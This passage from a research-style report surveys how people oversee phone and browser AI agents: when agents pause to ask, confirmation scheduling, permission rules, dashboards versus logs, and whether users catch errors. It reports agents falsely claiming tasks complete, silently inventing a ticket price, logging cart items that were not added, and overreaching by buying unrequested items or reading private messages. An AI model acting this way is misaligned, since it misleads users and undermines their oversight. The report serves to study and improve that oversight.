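In an agent-initiated pause, the agent stops on its own to ask the user for information, a choice or an approval, or to ask them to take over. The user then doesn't have to watch for the moment when the agent needs them, as long as the agent recognises that moment. The agent may order the wrong thing if it asks too rarely, but if it asks too often, the user might as well do the task by hand.

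### Four reasons to pause

| Reason | Phone example | Risk if the agent carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The user says "cancel my meeting tomorrow", and there are two | It cancels the wrong one |
| A choice that depends on preference | Several flavours of sparkling water share the lowest price | The user gets a flavour they dislike |
| A risky or private action | The next tap pays for an order or shares the user's location | The user can't easily get the money or the data back |
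| Being stuck | An app wants a login or shows a CAPTCHA | The agent repeats itself until it runs out of steps |

The calendar example comes from *Agent-Initiated Interaction in Phone UI Automation* (Kahlon, Galgani and colleagues, 2025). The sparkling water example comes from *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025), which describes a browser agent.

Each reason for stopping calls for a different request. If the agent is missing information, it can ask a plain question. If it needs the user's preference, it first has to show the options and how they differ. If it is about to take a risky action, it has already chosen the next step and needs a yes or no. If it is stuck, it usually needs the user to take over.

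A single request can give the agent several reasons to stop and ask. If the user says "send this doc to Alex", the agent may need to ask which Alex, and it may also need approval if the document is private.

### Needless questions and wrong assumptions

The user has to read and answer each question, then get back to what they were doing, and the run pauses until they reply. If the agent guesses wrong instead, the user has to find and correct the error, which may no longer be possible. As with verifying a tick, the agent should weigh the interruption and delay against the chance that its guess is wrong and the harm that would follow. If a question takes 15 seconds and exchanging the wrong item takes three minutes, the agent should ask when its guess has more than a one-in-twelve chance of being wrong. It should ask at a much lower chance of error when a message might go to the wrong person.

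The agent can only estimate these values, and people differ in how much an interruption bothers them. Kahlon and colleagues therefore had annotators rate how necessary each question was, from 1 to 5. Asking for the current password to change it scored 5. Asking whether an email should have a subject line scored 3. Asking whether to save a file in the default downloads folder scored 1, because it might annoy some users.

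### Can a model tell when to ask?

Kahlon and colleagues studied this question for phone agents. At every step, a model receives the user's instruction and the run so far, and must decide whether to contact the user and, if so, write the message.

One study defines the right moment to ask as when the agent needs the answer for its next action. If the user wants size 44 shoes, the agent doesn't ask about the brand until it reaches the brand options. This avoids irrelevant questions but can spread the relevant ones over a long run. Someone about to put the phone away might prefer to answer them all at the start, but that isn't always possible, since only about 20% of the needed questions in the study came up before the agent's first action.

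To build a dataset, two professional annotators went through 772 recordings of people using Android apps, covering more than 250 apps and 3,605 steps. They imagined operating the phone for a stranger, as in remote technical support, and marked where they would have to ask the user. They did so in 27.5% of the recordings and at about 6% of the steps.

In a sample of 100 of these contacts, 89 were requests for information, mostly a choice from a fixed set of options such as sizes or stations. Seven were confirmations and four were reports that the task was impossible. The study understates how often a real agent would have to stop, because it left out confirmations that a safety policy might require, such as one before every payment, and assumed that the agent never needs help navigating an app.

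Kahlon and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 with several kinds of input and instructions, and it did poorly. One of the two best versions was given both the screenshot and a text description of the screen, and listed the plausible next actions before deciding whether to ask. It recognised 62% of the moments when the annotators would have asked, but only 16% of its questions came at such a moment, so it asked almost four times as often as the annotators did. At that rate, a 28-step run would contain about six questions, of which about one would be necessary.

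Writing the question was much easier than deciding when to ask it. When this version asked at the right moment, 88% of its messages were adequate. Many of its unnecessary questions were requests for confirmation or navigation help.

Gemini 1.5 is old, and current models would probably do better. But the two annotators agreed only moderately on when to ask (a kappa of 0.64), so no model could agree perfectly with both of them.

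### Training an agent to ask

In *VeriOS*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2025) at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the phone maker OPPO tried training an agent to ask the user, instead of relying on instructions. They collected 622 screenshots from phones, tablets, desktops and websites. About 60% show a situation in which the agent should ask: missing information, multiple choices, a sensitive action, or an anomaly such as a pop-up or a lost connection. The rest show normal situations. For each situation that calls for a question, annotators wrote the question and the user's answer.

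The training turns each example into two exercises. In the first, the model sees the instruction and screenshot, names the situation and writes a question for the user. In the second, it also sees the question and answer, and chooses the action. The model does both exercises for one example before starting the next, which helps it learn how the two are connected. Reinforcement learning follows, with half the reward for recognising the situation and asking the right question, and half for the action.

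The table shows the percentage of correct actions for the larger trained model and for the best of 13 other agents in each situation:

| Situation | Best other agent | VeriOS |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choices | 23.8% | 47.6% |
| Missing information | 21.4% | 73.2% |
| Anomaly | 59.1% | 84.1% |
| Sensitive action | 81.5% | 94.1% |
| Normal | 72.0% | 70.1% |

The gains are large, and performance in normal situations hardly suffers. But the other agents appear to have acted without the user's answer, so part of the gain comes from the answer itself. Judging by the percentages, the test also seems to have contained only 14 screenshots with missing information. It used single screenshots rather than whole runs, so it doesn't show how many questions a user would face during a task.

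An agent also has to be able to use the user's answer. When Wu and colleagues added correct questions and answers to the instructions of untrained models, most got worse at normal steps, with one small model falling from 37.8% to 30.5%.

After the user answers, VeriOS has to act and can't ask again about the same screen. This rule prevents endless questioning, but if the user gives a vague answer such as "the usual one", the agent has to guess what it means.

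Wu and colleagues also describe two related approaches. *InquireMobile* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a phone agent to question the user in exceptional situations. *OS-Kairos* (2025) has the agent rate its own confidence and call on the user when the rating is too low. The user then learns that the agent is unsure, but not what it is unsure about.

### Choices the user doesn't know about

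Peng and colleagues built Morae, a browser agent for blind and low-vision people, after watching an ordinary browser agent hide choices from its users. Four people used the ordinary agent for a week. It reported 484 tasks as complete, but only 189 of them were. Of the 295 false reports, 113 came from errors in carrying out the task. The other 182 involved something the user hadn't specified. In 107 of these, the request lacked a detail, such as a travel date, and in the other 75, several options fit the request.

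Follow-up interviews about some of these tasks showed that in 95% of the ambiguous cases, participants hadn't realised they had a choice. Sighted people are in much the same position when their phone agent works in the background, because they don't see the alternatives either.

At each step, Morae chooses between four possibilities:

1. If it hasn't yet done something that the user's criteria require, such as sorting by price, it does that first.
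2. If it finds an ambiguity and has enough information for the user to make an informed choice, it pauses.
3. If it finds an ambiguity but lacks that information, it collects more.
4. If it finds no ambiguity, it carries on.

The underlying model looks for ambiguities by writing questions about the task, such as whether several products fit the request, and answering them from the screen and the history. For the sparkling water, Morae would sort the products by price, find the three tied for cheapest, and note their flavours and ratings before pausing. It then presents the choice as a small form with buttons or text fields.

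Peng and colleagues tested this method on 256 web tasks from the field study, half of which needed a pause. An agent succeeded if it paused at exactly the right step, or finished without pausing when none was needed.

| Method | Pause needed | No pause needed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to pause when a choice is unclear | 18.0% | 33.1% | 25.5% |
| Looking for ambiguities at every step, without planning | 41.1% | 27.9% | 34.5% |
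| OpenAI Operator | 50.8% | 55.5% | 53.1% |
| Morae | 65.6% | 44.8% | 55.2% |

Simply telling the model to pause when unsure worked badly. Checking for ambiguities at every step caught more of them but led to many premature questions. Morae reduced these by doing the necessary work before asking, but about 40% of its pauses were still wrong.

Morae's small overall lead over Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, depends on the mix of tasks. Morae did better on tasks that needed a pause and worse on the rest. If only 27.5% of tasks needed one, as in Kahlon and colleagues' phone recordings, Operator would lead 54% to 51% at the same success rates. Morae may still be the better choice, because a wrong purchase can do far more harm than an unnecessary question. Both results are from 2025, and Morae used GPT-4o.

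In a user study, ten blind and low-vision people each did nine web tasks, using Morae, Operator and the agent Morae is based on. With Morae, they completed more tasks, chose options that suited their preferences better and felt more in control of their choices. Whether the result suits the user is the right measure for this kind of pause. But participants did the tasks in a dedicated two-hour remote session, so the study is weak evidence of how it feels to get these questions in the middle of something else.

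### Scheduling confirmations in advance

An agent can't ask about an error it hasn't noticed, so another approach is to have it request confirmation at planned points, whether or not it suspects a problem. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) work out where to put those points in *When Should Users Check?*, a study of computer-use agents.

Researchers began by watching eight people use three desktop and browser agents. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the result. When it was wrong, people usually looked through the steps from the beginning until they found the first error. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while the agent repeated the remaining steps.

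The model calculates how long this process takes. Its variables are:

- *p*, the chance that the agent gets a step right
- *t*_confirm, the user's time to judge whether the work so far is correct
- *t*_diagnose, the time to inspect one earlier step
- *t*_correct, the time to explain the correction
- *t*_redo, the agent's time to repeat one step

Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next confirmation comes after step *j*. If the times are the same for every step, the expected time to finish is

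*T*(*i*, *j*) = *t*_confirm + *P*(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σₘ *P*(first error at *m*) × [(*m* − *i*) × *t*_diagnose + *t*_correct + (*j* − *m* + 1) × *t*_redo + *V*(*m* − 1)]

Here *m* runs from *i* + 1 to *j*, and *V*(*k*) is the shortest expected time to finish once the user has verified step *k*. The algorithm starts from the last step, which always has a confirmation, and works backwards to find the best next confirmation point from each position.

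The main benefit of confirming partway through is less repeated work. If an agent takes ten seconds per step and makes a mistake at step 2 of 12, a user who checks only at the end has to wait 110 seconds for it to repeat 11 steps. With a confirmation after step 4, it repeats only three steps, which takes 30 seconds. Every confirmation also takes time, so the model places them closer together where errors are likely. In a five-step example, the first two steps are 70% reliable and the others 85% to 90%. A user who has verified the first step confirms again after the second, third and fifth.

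Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images or played a cooking game. Each person supervised every kind of task twice, once with scheduled confirmations and once with a confirmation only at the end. The researchers planted an error early, in the middle or late in the run.

Scheduled confirmations reduced the average task time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%), and 81% of participants preferred them. Tasks took about 29% less time when the error came early, about 2% less when it came in the middle, and 4.5% more when it came late.

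However, all the runs in this comparison contained an error. In a run without one, the extra confirmations only add time. In the model, agents finish about a third of the tasks without an error, whereas leading phone agents now complete more than three quarters of MobileWorld's tasks. Better agents need fewer confirmations, and confirmations save less time when agents are better.

The model also leaves out the time an agent spends waiting for a user who isn't looking. In the study, people were already at the screen. If someone takes four minutes to notice their phone vibrated, the delay is far longer than the 36 seconds the schedule saved on average.

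Finally, the model counts only time and assumes that the agent can redo a wrong step, but the agent can't unsend a message. Zhou and colleagues suggest studying mandatory confirmations for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

### Rules written by the user

Users could decide in advance which actions always need approval. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent that used software tools rather than a phone's screen.

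Everyone saw the same 18 actions from one day of email, travel and errands. Eleven were necessary for the tasks. The other seven were overreach, or actions beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, a model let eight actions through and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

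| | User approves every action | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests for approval | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| User's total time | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rules blocked the least overreach. They led to fewer requests than having users approve everything, but once the time spent setting the rules is counted, the time saved could easily be due to chance. The agent completed nearly all the necessary actions in every group, including 94% when users approved everything and 97% with the model's review.

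The rules were weak because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach that the agent asked about, compared with 40% and 46% for the same kinds of request in the groups without rules. Users had personally approved 133 of the 148 cases that went through under the rules.

It is unclear why people with rules approved more. Some of them joined the study after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them. The difference from the model-reviewed group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons, so the comparison with approving every action is stronger.

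Users sometimes welcome it when an agent does more than they asked. Someone may be glad of a lounge pass they didn't request, especially if they aren't spending real money. When an agent pauses to ask, people may also approve an action they had ruled out. In 24 of 56 cases where participants had said beforehand that the agent should never do something, they approved it when asked.

A phone agent could make these requests more useful by saying when an action wasn't part of the task: "You didn't ask for a lounge pass. Buy one for $25?" Yan suggests turning repeated approvals into narrower rules. For example, if a user keeps approving messages to one person, the agent could offer to send those without asking but still ask about new recipients. For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

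### Getting the user's attention

When DroidRetriever pauses for a login, a payment or another sensitive page, such as a file deletion, the phone vibrates and shows a notification. A user can feel the vibration if the phone is in their pocket, but not if they left it in another room.

Morae plays a click when the agent presses a button, a typing noise when it enters text, a tone when it needs an answer and another sound when an action succeeds. Blind users can follow a run this way without having a screen reader announce every step. Most people would probably want only the tone for questions while their phone is in their pocket.

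A watch could show a short question and two or three answers, so the user wouldn't have to take out the phone. It would work for "Which meeting, 12:00 or 14:00?" but not for a seating plan or a login.

On any device, the notification should give the user enough information to decide whether to respond now. "Uber Eats needs you to log in. The DoorDash search is finished" is more useful than "Action required". Tapping the notification should also give the user the right kind of control. Many DroidRetriever interviewees wanted to send messages and transfer money themselves, so for them it should open the app for a takeover instead of offering an "Approve" button.

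### When nobody answers

According to its documentation, Mobilerun, a service that runs agents on phones, including cloud phones, handles questions and approvals differently. A question appears in the chat with options to tap, a text field or both. It stays open, and the service doesn't count the job as failed in the meantime. An approval card expires after about ten minutes. If the user later sends a new message, the assistant asks again. If the user doesn't reply for long enough, the assistant reports the job as incomplete and explains what it was waiting for.

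The expiry is a sensible precaution. Ten minutes after the agent asked, the price may have changed or the user may have bought the item elsewhere, so an old "yes" might approve something different. Each approval also covers only one request. But because of the expiry, a user who comes out of an hour-long meeting finds that nothing has happened and has to restart the exchange.

Mobilerun always requires an approval card for a short list of actions, including resetting a device, subscribing to a cloud phone and deleting a recording. Sending a message and paying in an app are not on the list, so an agent may do something the user considers risky without stopping to ask.

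If the user closes the chat, the assistant keeps working on the phone, and the user can see any unanswered question when they return. They can set up notifications for when the assistant finishes, fails or needs an answer. If an unexpected login screen appears, the assistant stops rather than trying again.

An agent can sometimes continue with other work while it waits for the user. If Uber Eats had required Irene to log in before the agent had searched DoorDash, the agent could have searched DoorDash first and returned to Uber Eats later. In DroidRetriever, a login at the start delays every later search.

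When a choice depends on the user's preference, the agent could also state a default and use it if the user doesn't reply in time: "I'll choose the highest-rated flavour in five minutes unless you pick another." This is reasonable while the item is in the cart and the user still has to approve the order. The agent should never treat silence as approval to make a payment or send a message.

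## Is a dashboard cheaper to check than a log or a video replay?

Even if an agent asks for help at the right moments, the user may want to look at the run in between. Whether a look is worthwhile depends on how much time and effort it takes, and reading the display is only part of that. In studies of coding, research and browser agents, people understood or verified finished runs faster with a structured display than with a log or a chat. DroidRetriever's dashboard is the closest equivalent on a phone, but its developers didn't measure how long people took to check it.

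### The four parts of a check

To check on an agent, the user switches from their own task to the agent's display, finds their place in the run, judges whether it is going well, and returns to their own task.

Returning to other work can take much longer than the check itself. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged the computers of 27 office workers for two weeks to see what happened after email and chat alerts. People who turned to their email took nine and a half minutes on average to go back to any of the programs they had left. They then needed about 16 more minutes to get back into the work, partly because they cycled through several open programs. After chat alerts, the detour lasted eight minutes and getting back into the work took another 11 or 12.

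Most of that time had little to do with the alert. Once people were in their email program, they opened messages about seven times as often as they had before the alert. Iqbal and Horvitz found that people were largely unaware of how long they spent in the program.

A ten-second look at an agent should interrupt someone for much less time than this. Emails often need replies, and individual cases vary enormously around the averages. But someone who unlocks a phone to check on an agent also sees every other notification, so a short look can turn into a long interruption too.

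The display can help users a little in returning to what they were doing. People went back sooner to windows that had stayed at least three-quarters visible than to windows that were mostly covered, though this may be because they kept their most important windows in view. The finding is still a reason to prefer a small panel to a full-screen dashboard, which hides whatever the user was doing.

Interruptions can also make people work harder without slowing them down. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), 48 people played a personnel manager answering emails. In some rounds, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them roughly every two minutes with a question. Not counting the time spent on the questions, people finished the interrupted rounds in about 20.5 minutes and the uninterrupted one in 22.8. They made no more errors when interrupted, though their emails were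 slightly shorter. But their stress rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale, and they reported more frustration, time pressure and effort.

A user who chooses when to check on an agent is probably under less strain than someone whose boss keeps phoning. Even so, timing a check only while the dashboard is open would leave out the switch from other work, the return to it and any stress. It would cover only the two parts of the check that the display affects most directly.

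### What each display demands

Suppose a user comes back to a run after several minutes. The table shows what they would have to do with a text log, a recording of the screen, and a dashboard like DroidRetriever's:

| Part of the check | Log | Video replay | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | Open the chat or log | Open the recording and start it | Open the dashboard |
| Finding one's place | Scroll back to the last entry read | Search for the last moment seen | Read the ticks and find the highlighted screen |
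| Judging | Read what the agent wrote about its actions | Watch what happened on the screen | Look at the saved pages and open any that seem doubtful |
| Returning | Close it and remember what came before | The same | The same |

A log or a replay takes longer to check the more steps the agent has taken since the last look. Runs on MobileWorld average 28 steps. If the agent writes 40 words per step, the log of an average run has more than 1,100 words and takes nearly five minutes to read in full. At Coati's pace, a recording of the run would last six minutes, or 45 seconds at eight times normal speed. Most people would skim the log and skip through the recording, but they would then have to guess which parts are safe to miss.

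The dashboard's checklist grows with the number of sub-tasks, not the number of steps. Irene's has two lines, however many steps each search takes. The dashboard should therefore help most after a long absence. If she last looked thirty seconds ago, the final two lines of a log contain everything new, and a dashboard may be no easier to check.

A checklist is short because it leaves out detail, so it helps Irene see where the agent is more than it helps her judge its work. If she doubts a tick, she has to open the trace and look at the screenshots, which is slower. A recording can also show things that screenshots miss, such as a pop-up that appeared and vanished between two of them.

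### What DroidRetriever's studies measured

Bian and colleagues claim that users can check their dashboard with little effort compared with long chat logs or video replays. People in their studies liked the dashboard, but the studies didn't directly test whether it takes less effort to check.

In the larger comparison, 22 people collected information in six ways: by hand, with DroidRetriever, with two AI search engines (Qwen and ChatGPT), with Claude Computer Use, and with Mobile-Agent-v2. For tasks across several apps, they rated their mental effort at 1.2 out of 5 with DroidRetriever and 4.4 by hand. DroidRetriever took about as long as people did by hand, so it didn't save time. These ratings compare delegating a task with doing it, and a good agent with a plain chat log might have saved just as much effort.

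Claude Computer Use, whose stream of chat messages was hard to follow, was the closest thing to a test of a log. In tasks across several apps, its reports were significantly less complete and less accurate than DroidRetriever's, even when users stepped in.

However, the two systems differed in much more than their displays. Claude Computer Use ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and looked at screenshots directly, while DroidRetriever gave Qwen-2.5-72B text descriptions of the screen. Claude often stopped after searching a single app or page, and its memory mixed useful findings with details of how it had reached them. The study doesn't show whether participants lost track because of the chat or because the agent was wandering. None of the six methods was a video replay.

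Bian and colleagues also recorded how long each task took and how much of that time users spent intervening. They didn't report how long users looked at the dashboard when they decided to leave the agent alone, which is how most checks end. Users rated their effort for the whole task, so the rating doesn't separate the effort of checking from the rest.

The interviews are more informative about the dashboard itself. Of the 13 people interviewed, 11 found the dashboard clear. Twelve named the progress display and the ability to take over at any time as the most valuable features, but that figure doesn't show how many would have chosen the dashboard alone. Some questions, such as one asking which mechanisms "most reassured" them, also invited favourable answers.

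One participant said they liked being able to let the agent run and "only occasionally check" that it was on track. Another found it difficult to spot Claude's mistakes without watching constantly. People could often recognise an error quickly in an app they knew well, but in an unfamiliar app they needed the trace to find out what had gone wrong. So the trace may matter most when the user can't tell from the current page whether it is the right one.

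### The same runs in different displays

A fairer test shows people identical runs and changes only the display. Three studies did this with other kinds of agent.

Yan and colleagues took ten excerpts from real sessions with a coding agent and wrote a multiple-choice question about each, covering what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. Twenty people answered five questions using the agent's ordinary text log and five using VibeTrace's diagrams. With VibeTrace, they needed 44 seconds per question instead of 100, and got 95% right instead of 76%.

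The difference is large and unlikely to be due to chance. But VibeTrace's developers chose the excerpts and wrote the questions, and several kinds of question suit a diagram that marks failed actions in red. In a separate session, eight experts could use any part of VibeTrace. Six spent most of their time on the diagrams, but the other two spent more than half of theirs in the chat, so a diagram doesn't make the text redundant.

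Zhao and colleagues compared AgentGUI with Hermes Dashboard, the standard viewer for the agent they used. Despite its name, Hermes Dashboard works much like a log, showing the agent's actions and their results in the same stream as its messages. The agent had worked for 19 to 40 minutes on each of four runs. It trained an image classifier in two of them, and in the other two it improved the instructions for a model that answers medical questions.

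Eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about one run in AgentGUI and about another in Hermes Dashboard. Both displays contained the same types of information, and the researchers told participants where to look for it. People took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with Hermes Dashboard. Their accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with Hermes Dashboard, though one person's 50% score on the latter accounts for part of the gap.

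AgentGUI was faster to check because of how it arranged the information. It has a chart of how long each activity took, whereas Hermes Dashboard users had to work this out from the times of the messages. AgentGUI saved 59 seconds on questions about these durations, and the reported statistics imply that all eight people were faster with it. It saved 74 seconds on questions about the files the agent had produced.

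*HANSEL* (2026) describes a display for finished runs of a browser agent and tests it on a task closer to what a phone user does at the end of a run. Fourteen people received an agent's answers to eight questions, such as how much a family would save with a museum membership. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had to submit the correct answer to each question, whether or not it was the agent's.

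With the baseline, people saw the agent's answer in a chat with links to its sources. HANSEL instead selects the web pages the answer depends on, opens them as the agent saw them, and highlights the relevant passages. Both also included a full record of the agent's steps. On tasks they got right, people took 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with the chat. They also rated their effort lower with HANSEL, at 2.9 out of 7 compared with 4.4 for the chat.

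| Display | Agent | People | Time with log or chat | Time with structured display | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeTrace | Coding | 20 | 100 s per question | 44 s | 56% |
| AgentGUI | Research and coding | 8 | 145 s per question | 90 s | 38% |
| *HANSEL* | Browser | 14 | 168 s per answer | 130 s | 22% |

HANSEL's smaller saving may be due to its harder task. A display can take someone straight to the right page, but they still have to read the prices and do the sums. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure of this.

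HANSEL's selected pages resemble the green pages in DroidRetriever's trace. Across 96 tasks, HANSEL cut 497 visited pages to 227, but the shorter display left out about 14% of the pages that people had marked as relevant to the answer. If the mistake is on an omitted page, the user has to notice that the page is missing.

Given these results, a well-organised display is probably quicker to read than a log on a phone too. The results are much weaker evidence of how much time and attention a check takes overall, because participants were looking at finished runs and had no work of their own to leave or return to. Even the fastest average, 44 seconds, is far longer than a glance. A quicker check also doesn't necessarily catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) examines that question for finished runs of a browser agent.

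### Checking while doing something else

In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied people who had their own work to do while a desktop agent ran. Before designing their system, the researchers asked 15 users of generative AI tools and three experts on computer-use agents about their habits. Twelve of the 18 moved on to other work during long tasks, and some kept switching back to check on the tool. One of them checked constantly for fear of losing the flow of the task.

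Sidekick adds a small window that stays on top of the user's work. It shows a thumbnail of the agent's screen, a one-sentence summary and a colour. After each action, a vision model compares the screens before and after it and decides whether the action had the intended effect. The colour depends on how many actions in a row have failed this test:

| Consecutive errors | Colour |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | Green |
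| More than 3 | Yellow |
| More than 6 | Orange |
| More than 8 | Red, and Sidekick pauses the agent |

When the user returns, the agent waits while Sidekick replays the completed actions on screenshots, with a spoken summary. Colours then show which changes are the most recent. If the user stays to watch, Sidekick reads out the agent's reasoning, marks its clicks and plays typing sounds.

In the experiment, 30 people did two-digit sums while an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied students' scores into a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet had three columns of 16 entries, and the researchers had told the agent to put two random errors in each column. Participants earned one point for a correct sum and three for a correct entry, but lost 12 for a wrong entry. The researchers chose this penalty because people had ignored the agent's errors when the penalty was smaller.

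Each person worked for eight sessions of eight minutes, two in each of four conditions:

- *Manual*: they did both tasks themselves.
- *Chat*: the agent filled in the spreadsheet and described its work in an ordinary chat window.
- *Peripheral text*: a small window also showed summaries of what the agent was doing, but its colour never changed.
- *Sidekick*: they had the chat and all of Sidekick's features.

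The agent's screen and the chat were behind the window with the sums, so people had to switch to see them.

| | Chat | Peripheral text | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors left in the spreadsheet | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 |
| Spreadsheet score | 78.9 | 68.9 | 98.4 |
| Total score | 148.3 | 138.9 | 162.6 |
| Switches between tasks | 13.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Monitoring time per switch | 12.8 s | 10.5 s | 8.6 s |

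Sidekick left about half as many errors as the chat, and participants did just as well at the sums. Its lead in total score over peripheral text was clear, but its lead over the chat could be due to chance. People who did everything themselves scored 115.

This is good evidence that a display can make checks more effective, but weaker evidence that it makes them quicker or easier. Monitoring time per switch was a third shorter with Sidekick than with the chat, but neither that difference nor the difference in the number of switches was statistically significant. Participants rated their overall workload about the same with all three displays.

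Everyone in the Sidekick condition had all the features at once, so the study doesn't show which one helped, or whether a replay would work without the colour signals. Twenty-one participants praised the colours, 19 the summaries, 13 the marks on recent changes and 12 the thumbnails. One used the replay to see which cell the agent had just edited.

The window's colour may not have changed for most of the planted errors. It turns yellow only after more than three wrong actions in a row, and the agent planted two wrong entries per column. An entry can take several actions, so two wrong entries might have been enough to turn it yellow. If not, the colours would have shown people when the agent was stuck, but people would have found the wrong scores some other way.

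Chang and colleagues suspect that the unchanging colour in the peripheral text condition gave people a false sense of security. One participant said it "made it seem everything was fine". A phone notification that reads "in progress" for six minutes could have the same effect. Other participants found they couldn't do sums and read the summaries at the same time. More signals aren't always better. One person preferred the plain chat because Sidekick had "too many things going on".

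Unlike phone users, participants had a computer screen with room for a permanent window, and they switched tasks about every 40 seconds. Someone who has put their phone away for five minutes sees no colours and has more to catch up on when they return, so a short replay might be more useful than it was in the experiment. Iqbal and Horvitz proposed something similar in 2007, after noticing that some people repeatedly pressed "undo" to remind themselves what they had been doing.

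### How often is a check worth making?

The cheaper a check is, the more often it makes sense to look. A simple calculation shows by how much. It is an illustration with invented figures, and it concerns checks that the user makes while the agent keeps working, not confirmation points at which the agent stops. Let

- *c* be the cost of one check, in minutes of the user's time,
- *r* be the number of errors per minute of running,
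- *w* be the cost to the user of each minute that the agent wastes after an error, and
- *T* be the time between checks.

Checking costs *c*/*T* per minute of running. An error occurs on average halfway between two checks, so the agent wastes *T*/2 minutes before the user finds it. The total cost per minute is therefore

*c*/*T* + *rwT*/2

This is lowest when the two terms are equal, at

*T* = √(2*c*/(*rw*))

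Suppose the agent makes one serious error every 30 minutes (*r* = 1/30). A six-minute run would then go wrong about 18% of the time, which is close to the failure rate of the best agents on MobileWorld. Suppose also that a wasted minute costs the user only 12 seconds (*w* = 0.2), because they are busy with something else. If a dashboard cuts the cost of a check from 40 seconds to 10, the results are:

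| Cost of one check | Best interval | Total cost per hour of running |
|---|---|---|
| 40 s | 14.1 minutes | 5.7 minutes |
| 10 s | 7.1 minutes | 2.8 minutes |

Checking a dashboard takes a quarter of the effort of checking a log or a video replay, so the user should check twice as often. The total effort then falls only by half, but the user finds errors in half the time.

The saving is smaller if the display affects only part of the check. If switching and returning add 20 seconds with either display, full checks take 60 and 30 seconds, and the total falls by 29% instead of 50%. A designer who has already made the dashboard quick to read may therefore gain more by making it quicker to open and leave.

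The formula also assumes that a check takes the same time however long the user has been away. That is roughly true of a checklist but not of a replay. A user who watches everything at eight times normal speed spends 7.5 minutes per hour of running, however many checks they split it into. That alone is more than the formula's total with 40-second checks. A replay is quick to check only if the user can skip most of it.

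For a typical phone run, both intervals in the table are longer than the run. With these figures, a user is better off leaving a six-minute run alone and looking at the result. But if they are waiting for that result, so that each wasted minute loses them a full minute (*w* = 1), a single check halfway through saves them 18 seconds on average, which justifies a 10-second look at a dashboard but not 40 seconds with a log.

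All of this applies only if errors can be undone and waste only time. Checking more often does little to prevent an agent from messaging the wrong person, so the agent should ask for approval before it sends a message.

The calculation also assumes that every check finds the error. If a 10-second check has an independent 50% chance of finding it each time, the best interval between checks falls to about four minutes and the total time lost rises from 2.8 to 4.9 minutes per hour. That is still slightly better than a 40-second check that never misses. The 10-second check loses its advantage if it finds fewer than 40% of errors each time.

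Repeated checks of the same display are rarely independent chances to catch a mistake. If the agent puts the wrong milk in the cart and ticks "add milk to the cart", the tick looks just as convincing the second time. A user who relies on the checklist could check every minute and never find the mistake.

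## Do people who check a run find its mistakes?

People often miss an agent's mistakes, even when they have several minutes to inspect a finished run and know that it may be wrong. In experiments with browser and coding agents, they missed about a third to three fifths of the wrong results, and often felt sure of their judgement. None of these experiments used a phone agent.

### A family trip to the aquarium

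In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report three studies of the browser agent Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Magentic-UI shows its plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Users can edit the plan and take over the browser.

In the opening study, participants ran three tasks at once. One of nine completed attempts to put a pizza in a cart produced the wrong result, as did five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers. The hardest task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets if they went four times a year. Ten of the twelve completed attempts at this were wrong. With so few attempts, the true error rate for this task could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 95%.

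The most common error, which affected six participants, was that the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three noticed, but none of the three got to the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay a different price. Only two people became aware of that assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

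A person would answer the question by finding the prices, multiplying the day tickets by four and subtracting one total from the other. An agent that does the same with an invented ticket price leaves a trace that looks just as sensible. If its estimate for the five-year-old's ticket is $5 too low, the day-ticket total for four visits is $20 too low. The arithmetic is correct, so the user can find the error only by noticing that one of the numbers has no source.

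Some participants dismissed their doubts. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, but decided "I'm just gonna trust it". In the pizza task that went wrong, the participant read and believed a log that listed three items as added to the cart when there were only two.

### Three ways to summarise a run

Magentic-UI's trace was long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three shorter displays by hand:

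- A *flowchart* showed the main actions as connected boxes.
- A *cited summary* explained the answer in a paragraph, with links to screenshots.
- A *specification* listed the requirements that the answer had to meet, ticked if the agent had met them, and the assumptions that the agent had made.

Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the opening study, judged whether the answers from finished runs were correct. They could always open the full trace as well.

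| Display | Wrong answers spotted | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

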